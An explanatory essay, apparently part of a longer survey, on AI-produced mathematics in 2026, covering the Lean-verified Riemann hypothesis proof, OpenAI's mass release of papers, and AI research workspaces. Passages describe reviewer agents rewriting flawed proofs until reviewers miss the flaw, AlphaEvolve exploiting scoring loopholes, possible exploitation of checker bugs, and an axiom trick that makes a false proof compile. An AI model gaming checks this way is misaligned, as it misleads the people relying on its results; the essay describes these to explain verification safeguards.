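The proof grew out of a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis in which curves over finite number systems replace the primes. Roughly, Stepanov counted the points on a curve by building a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated 50 times at every point, there are at most 20 points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, a difficulty Alpöge compares to that of differentiating a whole number.

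Alpöge had found a simpler setting where two ideas worked together, and says he guided the work to the analogous situation for the primes. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function for one group of symmetries into one for another. Each lift imitates one repeat of the zero. Handling the primes up to X takes about √X lifts, or about a million for the primes up to a trillion.

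Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*) and admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage can't tell how much of this is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power.

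### How a proof that compiles can mislead

Eight days before the release, Buzzard published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria. The questions are whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

Compiling isn't enough, partly because a project can compile without Lean ever checking the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns authors to make sure that the build includes the file with that theorem.

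An author can also assume the answer. With Mathlib loaded, this compiles:

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and here the axiom is the Riemann hypothesis itself. The command `#print axioms riemannHypothesis` reveals this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, no matter how many files separate them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets people treat equivalent objects as the same, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. If a proof is unfinished, the list also includes `sorryAx`.

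Somebody could also define a different `RiemannHypothesis` that just means 1 = 1, and the last line of the proof would look the same. The comparator program guards against this. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then builds the submission in a sandbox, which keeps its code away from the rest of the computer, and checks that the submitted theorem and every definition behind it match the trusted file. Lean's reference manual recommends this for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

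The last danger is a bug in the checker. People, automated tools and AI systems write Lean proofs in different ways, but Lean translates them all into one detailed form, which a small program called the kernel checks. The kernel will reject any bad proof that a bug elsewhere in Lean may produce, but a bug in the kernel may cause it to accept a proof of something false.

In the summer of 2026, Ramana Kumar used a kernel bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and replacing n with 3n + 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the fake proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. 腾讯科技's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026) describes the episode when discussing Hales's essay on Lean's reliability, published on Tao's blog in October. Hales considers reliability the most important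 thing in mathematics, and he wrote the essay when AI had just made such bugs easier to find.

Some people worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Still, he took the bugs seriously enough to spend part of his leave, before his first child was born, on con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under his close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, announced on October 15 that the new version included con-leche and con-ron, a Rust translation of it that doesn't rely on Lean's compiler. Five weeks later, both were given the Riemann hypothesis proof to check.

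### Certified in a day

Andrew Sutherland of MIT put his results online as each check finished. By the evening of November 20, all the files had compiled, and the five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results for the kernels:

| Checker | Result by 22:05 UTC on November 20 |
|---|---|
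| Lean's own kernel, on each compiled file | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes |
| lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Declined, because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof |
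| Lean's own kernel, on the whole proof at once | Still running |

The older checkers declined the proof, rather than rejecting it, because it contained something they couldn't handle. The newer con-leche could handle it. These checkers read an exported file of about 62 gigabytes that contains only the finished proof. They don't run the submitted code, so a malicious program in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

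The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same export, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own statement. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran four checks himself. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that none found an error, and that nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five results depend.

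An error could still have slipped through if Lean's logic were inconsistent, or if every checker had a bug that accepted the same mistake. The proof that con-leche is correct reduces the first worry to whether set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians accept. But Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular. A false result would have needed a bug in con-leche and a second bug in the official kernel that hid the first.

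It's a little uncomfortable that Claude wrote both the proof and one of its checkers, con-leche, and that Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. This would worry me more if con-leche were the only checker, but other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean, and anyone can download the export and repeat the runs. Maier reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero", and that seems right.

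On the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, announced Alessandro Masullo's claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself says the 940-page manuscript is far from ready. Persiflage thought Vakil shouldn't have posted it because his position implied an endorsement. Anyone with a big enough computer could test Alpöge's proof, but readers of a long manuscript often have little except reputation to go on until specialists have worked through it.

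Checking these proofs required powerful computers. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof in September, he ran out of memory, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. For the Riemann proof, volunteers used university servers. De Moura warns that external checkers can't yet handle the libraries of over a billion lines that people are now proposing. He wants checkers that recheck only what has changed.

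### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers soon tried to shrink the proof. Their project found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). The rest built the tools for it, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting unused code would have removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a version that he, his colleagues and Claude had rewritten. Its compact edition had about 76,000 lines, and its readable edition had about 300,000, with explanations and a guide to the code. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented server. The compact edition takes one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory if Mathlib is already compiled.

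By the next day, Rubinstein had checked the compact edition. Its five statements are identical to the originals, and all six kernels accepted it, including the slow ones that were still running on the long version when Sutherland posted his table. Rubinstein couldn't use comparator's sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland ran the same check with the sandbox and got the same result.

The rewrite showed that the proof was long mostly because of how Claude had first written it. According to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge admitted on November 23 that his code was full of garbage but noted that it compiles. He also said the 250,000-page prose version he had mentioned was a joke. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, had found the 250,000 pages more surprising than the claim itself. Jay's estimate that the compact proof corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages relies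 on the same figure, so it means little.

The sphere-packing team had also found it better to rewrite machine-written code than to tidy it. Gauss's clean-up pass had removed a quarter of the lines there, and Claude's rewrite removed more than 99%. But the compact edition was meant to be as short as possible, which doesn't necessarily make it easy to read or reuse. The readable edition comes closer to that, but is four times as long.

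A correct proof has some uses even if no one understands it. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, under which the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 · n · log log n. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Someone had already formalized the equivalence in Lean, so volunteers could combine it with Alpöge's theorem to prove the inequality without anyone having to understand the theorem's proof.

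### What people understand so far

Maier noted that at first nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. But volunteers quickly began to work out its structure and tried to recover a blueprint from the code.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and three stages. The first stage, by far the hardest, uses the theta lifts and much else from modern number theory to prove an upper bound on a sum over primes. The bound grows only slightly faster than √x. It holds on certain intervals, each running from some Y to Y^1.5, and these occur arbitrarily far out on the number line.

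The second stage rules out zeros whose real part is more than ½. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sum swing up and down by roughly x^0.6. When x is a trillion, that is about 16 million, while √x is a million. The gap grows with x, and the swings would eventually exceed the bound. The third stage uses the fact that the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line. A zero to the left would have a partner to the right, where the second stage has already ruled zeros out.

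The volunteers behind the atlas used Lean to check the later stages separately, assuming the ceiling, so a reader who knows some analysis can study them without the theta lifts. Rubinstein has written a longer guide with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. The first version, on November 21, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and the inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Lean has verified the theorem, so readers don't have to wonder whether the argument works, but they still need an explanation for each of the thirteen.

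Two days of work produced a list of what remains to be explained, so proofs of problems this famous may spend less time in Tao's queue of results waiting to be digested. Less famous theorems will attract fewer volunteers. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal, and looks forward to learning about the proof as mathematicians come to understand it together. Alpöge plans to give talks and write the argument up properly. He could then meet Tao's standard that authors should be able to give an expert talk on what they publish, though only after publishing.

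### Tao's forecast

In March 2026 Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis by itself in one shot. He expected people with strong AI tools to do better, and thought that mathematicians could take any complete proof apart and simplify it.

Alpöge's account fits the first part of this well. He worked with Claude for about six weeks and brought in a setting he had already found. Claude's earlier attempt had produced only a by-product. This is weak evidence that Claude needed him, because the earlier attempt may have used a weaker model, and nobody has reported running the later model on the problem without a number theorist. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes without expert guidance two months earlier, so the advantage of having an expert may not last long.

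Few people expected the proof so soon. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, noted that a week earlier forecasters were still predicting a proof in 2035.

Tao was also right that people could simplify the proof, which shrank more than 200-fold in five days. But Claude did much of the simplifying, and a shorter proof isn't always easier to follow. The separate stages in the atlas and Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses are closer to taking the proof apart, since a specialist can work on one without waiting for the others.

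## OpenAI's October 2026 release: publishing hundreds of AI proofs at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Lean had checked fewer than half of the results. Most of the problems have far fewer followers than the Riemann hypothesis, which is so famous that dozens of people spent a weekend checking its proof six weeks later.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published the papers in a public GitHub repository, grouped by problem, with Lean proofs for many of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the results came from an internal model that the public couldn't use. By Leech and colleagues' count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. A complete Lean proof came with 42% of the results.

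The papers cover geometry, computer science, algebra and other fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. One combinatorics result is that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that points exactly 1 apart always have different colors. Seven are enough, so the smallest possible number is now six or seven.

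Some of the improvements are tiny. A new method multiplies two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, and Aaronson puts the exponent on the logarithm at roughly 0.9999999999999 instead of 1. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The computer scientist Subhash Khot posed this conjecture in 2002. A unique game is a list of equations such as x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and x − z = 3, where the numbers go around a clock with, say, five hours. The first two equations give x − z = 2, so no choice of x, y and z satisfies all three, although any two can hold at once. If some choice satisfies every equation, a computer can find it quickly by trying each value for one unknown and working out the others. The conjecture says that, on a clock with enough hours, it is NP-hard to distinguish long lists in which almost all the equations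 can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Computer scientists had already worked out many consequences of the conjecture. In the Max Cut problem, for example, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. The proof immediately made these conditional results unconditional.

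Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, began reading the paper that evening. Her husband, Aaronson, published her text messages about it on his blog. She described a completely new way of encoding answers, with a random test that detects bad ones. She called it "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI. The paper cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies despite known impossibility results. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what the random test guarantees, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper. She still expected to learn a lot from the paper.

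### Errors, mismatches and unreadable papers

OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more papers to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify some assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

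Seventeen papers out of 722 is about 2%, which isn't bad for work that no referee had seen. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. But the figure covers only the first few days, when people had read very little. Lean would have caught a sign error, so any further mistakes are most likely in results without a complete formal version. OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

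Even where a Lean proof exists, it may not prove what the paper states. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the formal versions diverge from the papers, some significantly. A reader who sees a Lean proof may trust a theorem that Lean never checked. For the Riemann hypothesis, people only had to compare the statement with Mathlib's. This release requires them to check about 156 sets of statements, some with unfamiliar definitions, against the papers, and four days after publication nobody had confirmed that they matched.

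Avigad and colleagues also called most of the papers impenetrable. In *Why are we even doing all this?*, the physicist Gambhir (2026) mocked the release by comparing it to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, and so every correct proof along with every wrong one. The comparison fits the unformalized papers but is less fair to the formalized ones, because Lean can check their proofs, while Borges's librarians had no way to identify the correct books.

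An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed feedback, would correct errors promptly or withdraw the papers, and considered publishing research manuscripts an iterative process. OpenAI also promised better citations and explanations in future releases.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI had asked mathematicians for advice before the release, partly because its September 8 announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem had caused so much anger. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the announcement had raised questions over outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and that the underlying issue was whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools to work on discoveries they haven't published. OpenAI said that an internal model had produced the proof in an effort that began on September 1, four days after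 the company started training the model.

Lean can't settle a dispute like this, because a formal proof contains no record of where its ideas came from. The evidence would be in the prompts, the model's reasoning and the dates of people's notes, and the company holds much of it. Tao fears that researchers will keep promising ideas to themselves. That could happen even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, because researchers may hold back if they only suspect that a company might use their ideas.

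On September 11 Tao and 24 other Fields medalists, including Maryna Viazovska and James Maynard, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao said they had skipped wider consultation because the matter was urgent. The medalists wrote that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Like Tao in his August essay, they argued that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas but has become a benchmark for companies. They also objected that companies often rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work and raises severe questions of attribution and plagiarism.

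They accepted that AI could improve and speed up genuine study, but they made no specific demands, so a company could agree with everything they said and carry on as before. A few days earlier, Tao (2026) had proposed that companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. That would reward the right thing, but people would have to judge the winner, since no proof assistant can check whether something is insightful.

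### The advisory group

After the declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist who had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members are unpaid and, apart from keeping confidences, haven't signed anything that limits what they say in public.

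On September 21, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The model's progress had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. The advisory group asked mathematicians how a company should release such results and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on September 29, a week before the release.

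The advice opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI declined, writing on October 6 that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences because this helps it develop tools for scientists. It added that it was working to release the model responsibly. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers also objected to the secrecy.

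### Two releases that formalizers praise

Avigad and colleagues are among the harshest critics of the October release, but they praise OpenAI's unit distance result and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid of 100 points, with neighbors 1 apart, has 180 such pairs. A finer grid does better when n is large. If neighbors are ⅕ apart, a step of 5 across has length 1, and so does a step of 3 across and 4 up, because 3² + 4² = 5². With well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes how an OpenAI model disproved this on May 20, 2026. For infinitely many n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where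 δ is a fixed positive number.

OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper in which Gowers, Noga Alon, Will Sawin, Daniel Litt and other experts commented on it, so several people who could explain the proof had read it before the public did. Aaronson (2026) wrote at the time that readers could also follow how the model reached the result in its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. Formalizers then built on the proof by formalizing the class field theory it needs in Lean.

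Anthropic's result was about how many zeros of the zeta function could lie off the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them. It came from Claude's earlier attempt at the hypothesis, which Alpöge and Furman examined. The later proof showed that no zeros lie off the line, so the earlier result now adds nothing to what is known about the zeta function. But people who learned its method may still be able to use it on related functions for which the hypothesis remains open.

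Each of these releases covered one result, which experts had reviewed. OpenAI had also shown that a slightly larger release could be orderly. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized every one in Lean. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in total. The manuscripts ran to 249 pages, but noze points out that one file listed the twelve main results, with the name and location of each Lean statement and the axioms its proof used. Anyone checking that the formal statements were right had only twelve to read.

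In October, by contrast, fewer than half of the results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI could presumably have released the results in batches as it formalized them, but some mathematicians would then have kept working on problems that the company had already solved.

### Are unreadable proofs a debt?

Programmers call the extra work that a shortcut leaves for later "technical debt". Cohn, who helped develop the method behind Viazovska's sphere-packing proof, applied the term to AI-generated mathematics in September. He argues that AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. They often produce what he calls "math slop", which may be correct and original but is cryptic and full of unnecessary calculations. Human work often starts out this way too, but mathematicians try hard not to leave it like that. If a company publishes a proof at this stage, other people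 have to do the rest of the work, and they get less credit.

Cohn also describes an informal bargain in which mathematicians publish open problems as invitations to others, and whoever solves one tries to help everyone understand the solution and poses new problems in return. Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and he considers this a gain even for himself because her solution opened up work he could contribute to. An impenetrable proof settles the problem but gives other mathematicians much less in return.

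The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect their subject from AI, went further on October 7. It called the release a display of power, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Tao reposted its statement. Aaronson replied that anyone may solve open problems, including a company people dislike. He sees no public interest in asking companies to leave these problems alone, and expects that anybody with an AI subscription will soon be able to solve them too.

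The Unique Games proof is strong evidence for Aaronson's side, because computer scientists could use the result immediately. They had spent two decades working out what would follow from the conjecture, and those consequences hold whether or not anyone can read the proof. With verified answers, people also know which statements are true and can stop looking for counterexamples to them.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, would call the Navier–Stokes result an answer but not yet a solution, because a solution must be both logically correct and intelligible to people. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, as saying that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding." They also recall the opposite problem, which arose in the 1970s when William Thurston announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without giving sufficiently complete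 proofs. Two critics later warned that such work could become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration." Mathematicians were therefore leaving one another proofs to complete long before AI, although they usually also supplied ideas that others could understand.

Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which most number theorists haven't been able to follow. Even if the proof is valid, he writes, it hasn't had the impact one would hope for. Mathematicians also dispute whether it is correct, which a Lean version would settle, so the comparison fits the unformalized October papers much better than the formalized ones. A paper that nobody has checked and nobody can read may even do harm, because a student who wants to work on the problem can't tell whether it is still open.

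Readers can now use AI to help clean up these papers. Claude helped to shorten the Riemann proof more than 200-fold, and Moshkovitz got a usable statement out of the Unique Games paper by asking a model. This makes the work less tedious than Cohn feared, but somebody still has to want to do it. That is likely for the Unique Games Conjecture, but much less likely for most of the other 371 results. The First Proof project recruited 30 experts to grade 39 submissions of AI proofs. At that rate, the October papers would need about 550 experts.

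### arXiv's limit on submissions

Mathematicians usually post new work on arXiv, a free server for papers in mathematics, physics and other fields. Its moderators check that each paper is suitable but don't referee it. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month.

Two papers a month is more than most researchers write, so the limit mostly affects people who submit a lot. It also delays a careful author who happens to finish three papers at once.

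One person would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 papers under this rule. Publishing on GitHub spared the moderators the work of handling them, but it left OpenAI in charge of the only official copy, including the record of corrections.

### What a usable release would contain

The advisory group's recommendations are the most detailed answer so far. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group treats papers that somebody understands like any other mathematics. The responsible mathematician should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. For results that nobody understands yet, the group asks companies to provide much more:

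| What the group recommends | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature for related ideas and cite them | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Write each proof like a normal paper, with a friendly introduction | Published papers that were mostly very hard to read |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
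| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for every result | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average amount of computing |
| Formalize proofs where possible, and provide a trusted file for checking the statement | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many it failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, about 4,000 |
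| Pay for people to understand the results, with independent nonprofits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

The group wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, even if nobody understands them. This is looser than Tao's rule that authors should be able to give an expert talk on anything they publish, which would have kept out nearly all of the October papers. The group's rule seems better for results as important as the Unique Games Conjecture. In exchange, the group expects a company that publishes proofs nobody understands to take responsibility for making sure people eventually understand them. Mathematicians, not the company, should still direct that work.

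OpenAI could provide some of the missing items with very little effort. It already had the prompts, and in August it had published the kind of list that lets readers find each formal statement. The group also asks for a record of how the company came to use AI on each problem, which would have helped in the Navier–Stokes dispute. OpenAI would write this record itself, but outsiders could compare it with the dates of their own work.

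The group's list could also map which papers depend on which, like the graph in a blueprint. One sign error invalidated three papers, and a reader of the second or third needed to know about the first. Fortnow's site already lists the results in a few fields, with a badge beside each one that has a Lean version. A badge showing that a named person had compared the Lean statement with the paper would be more useful.

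## The AI Co-Mathematician and Lean assistants: workspaces for one mathematician

OpenAI's model produced most of the October results from a single prompt, with no mathematician working alongside it. Google DeepMind built its AI Co-Mathematician for one person to work on a problem for days or weeks with a team of AI agents, changing direction at any time. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) presented the system in May in *AI co-mathematician*. They argue that ordinary chatbots suit research badly because each conversation disappears, and researchers have to move results by hand between the chatbot, their own programs and a proof checker.

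### How the workspace is organized

Each project has a workspace, a set of shared files that all the agents can read and add to. The user talks mainly to one agent, the project coordinator. It gives each goal to a workstream, a separate line of work whose own coordinator calls on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor. In their version the sofa has to get around both left and right turns, and the user wants to prove an upper limit on its area. The session goes like this:

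1. The user uploads a paper on the problem. The coordinator asks which variants matter and whether any proven limit will do, then drafts goals. Work starts once the user approves them.
2. One workstream looks up the methods that people used for earlier limits.
3. Another proves that a certain computer search would give a valid limit, and a coding agent writes the program.
4. A third runs the search, which turns out to be too slow. The coordinator asks the user for a better way to discard hopeless cases, and the user suggests one.
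5. Each workstream writes a report, and several reviewer agents have to approve it.

The coding agent can't mark its program as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer accepts them. Records of failed approaches stay in the shared files, where the user and the agents can consult them before trying something else. If a workstream can't get its report past the reviewers, it delivers the report with a prominent warning.

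The reports also have margin notes. Some give the source of a claim, such as a published paper or the user's own suggestion, and others mark passages that the reviewers kept disputing. Tao worries that AI polishes away the traces that show readers where a proof is difficult, and these notes restore some of those traces.

### What mathematicians did with it

Marc Lackenby used the system on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group by a presentation, a list of generators and the relations they satisfy. A presentation is "just finite" if the group is finite but removing any relation makes it infinite. For example, one generator a with the relation a² = 1 is a just finite presentation of the group with two elements. The relations a⁴ = 1 and a⁶ = 1 together give the same group, but that presentation isn't just finite,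 because either relation alone still gives a finite group. The problem asks whether every finite group has a just finite presentation.

The system set up one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. It first produced a proof, but a reviewer agent found a gap in it. Lackenby saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" in the proof, read the reviewer's objection and realized he knew how to fill the gap. The agents then wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. He generalized it, added examples and sent it back for a last review, which found two minor issues.

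Gergely Bérczi began with a note that set out his conjectures, the known methods and a hint from an earlier experiment with AlphaEvolve, another Google system. The agents calculated that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2, and corrected the statement before looking for a proof. They produced proofs of two conjectures, and people were still checking those proofs in May. Bérczi noticed the key idea because of one of the margin notes. Semon Rezchikov got a proof of a lemma he needed, and it held up under careful checking. He also found that another approach was a dead end much sooner than he would have alone, which he thought could have saved him a week.

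These accounts come from the developers, who acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. Rezchikov said other AI systems had failed on his problem, but nobody ran a controlled comparison. Lackenby thinks the system works best when the user knows the area, and his case supports this, since someone less familiar with it might have discarded the flawed proof.

The best numbers come from Epoch AI, which tested the system on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. The developers didn't see the problems. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, scored 19%. Some of the improvement may have come from extra computing, because the system had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on its use of the model. No person could step in during the test, so the score doesn't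 measure collaboration with a mathematician, which is what the system is designed for. The score is also out of date, since Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the best models at 94% on FrontierMath by September.

The reviewer agents are the weak point. An agent that can't repair a flawed argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw, and people may then struggle to find it too. In other cases the agents never agree, and the argument gets worse with each round. Users learned to recognize these "death spirals" and to distrust the output. Tao expected training to teach models to please a grader, but here a model did much the same without further training, just because it had to get past a reviewer.

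### People write the score, machines search

An ordinary program can replace the AI reviewer if the goal is an object that a computer can measure. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025), which Tao co-authored, tests one such system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. A person writes a program that scores candidate answers. A language model writes variations on the best answer-generating programs so far, the scoring program rates their output, and the best ones go into the next round.

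For example, suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. The score could be the number of links minus a penalty for each forbidden loop. A traditional search would add or remove one link at a time, while AlphaEvolve changes the program that builds the network. This helps because the best network is very regular, with exactly seven links at every point, so a short program can describe it. In most of the experiments, the evolving programs were themselves search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one call to the language model could lead to millions of attempts that each take little compute.

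Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. On one easy test problem, many runs of a cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars, but the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions for a harder one. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists among the successes an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 Olympiad. The search can find such an arrangement, but someone still has to prove it is optimal.

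In one case AI systems supplied the proof too. The finite field Kakeya problem is to determine how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction, in a space whose coordinates follow clock arithmetic. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google's Deep Think model proved that the construction works, and a third system, AlphaProof, formalized the proof in Lean. Two other constructions led Tao to write papers of his own.

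The searches also exploited mistakes in the scoring. In an example Tao described on his blog, the team wanted polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first scoring program treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the program couldn't tell the distances apart. A person looking at the picture would notice this immediately, but a loophole in a more abstract problem could be much harder to spot.

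That was the situation in late 2025. Half a year later, in the Co-Mathematician's sofa session, agents wrote the search program and its tests, and the person contributed an idea about geometry.

### Verifying your own paper in Lean

Lean is much harder to fool than either an AI reviewer or a homemade scoring program, and mathematicians who can't write Lean can now use it on their own papers. Mitchell Taylor and two collaborators published instructions in November 2026. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, offer prompts for any paper of under 150 pages that relies on nothing outside itself and Mathlib. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes a similar method. Combined, their advice looks roughly like this:

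1. Learn to read Lean statements, which takes far less time than learning to write proofs. Taylor's group practiced with a game in which a model translated a theorem into Lean twice, once with a subtle mistake, and the players had to find the mistake.
2. Install Lean, Mathlib and a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. Muñoz-Lahoz, in *Autoformalize your Math*, guides complete beginners through this. Armstrong recommends a $200-a-month subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both, and a server that keeps working after the laptop is closed.
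3. Put the paper in a private repository, along with other proofs of the same theorem if there are any. An agent can then choose the proof that is easiest to formalize.
4. Have an agent map out the proof and write the definitions, main theorems and key lemmas in Lean. Read these before the proofs begin. Armstrong's agents then "freeze" the statements so that no agent can change them later.
5. Let the agents fill in the proofs. Armstrong uses up to 12 at a time. A cheap model writes most of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest.
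6. Compile the finished project, check that it has no `sorry` and no unusual axioms, and read the main statement again.
7. Publish the statement and its definitions separately from the proof, with an explanation, so that other people can check them.

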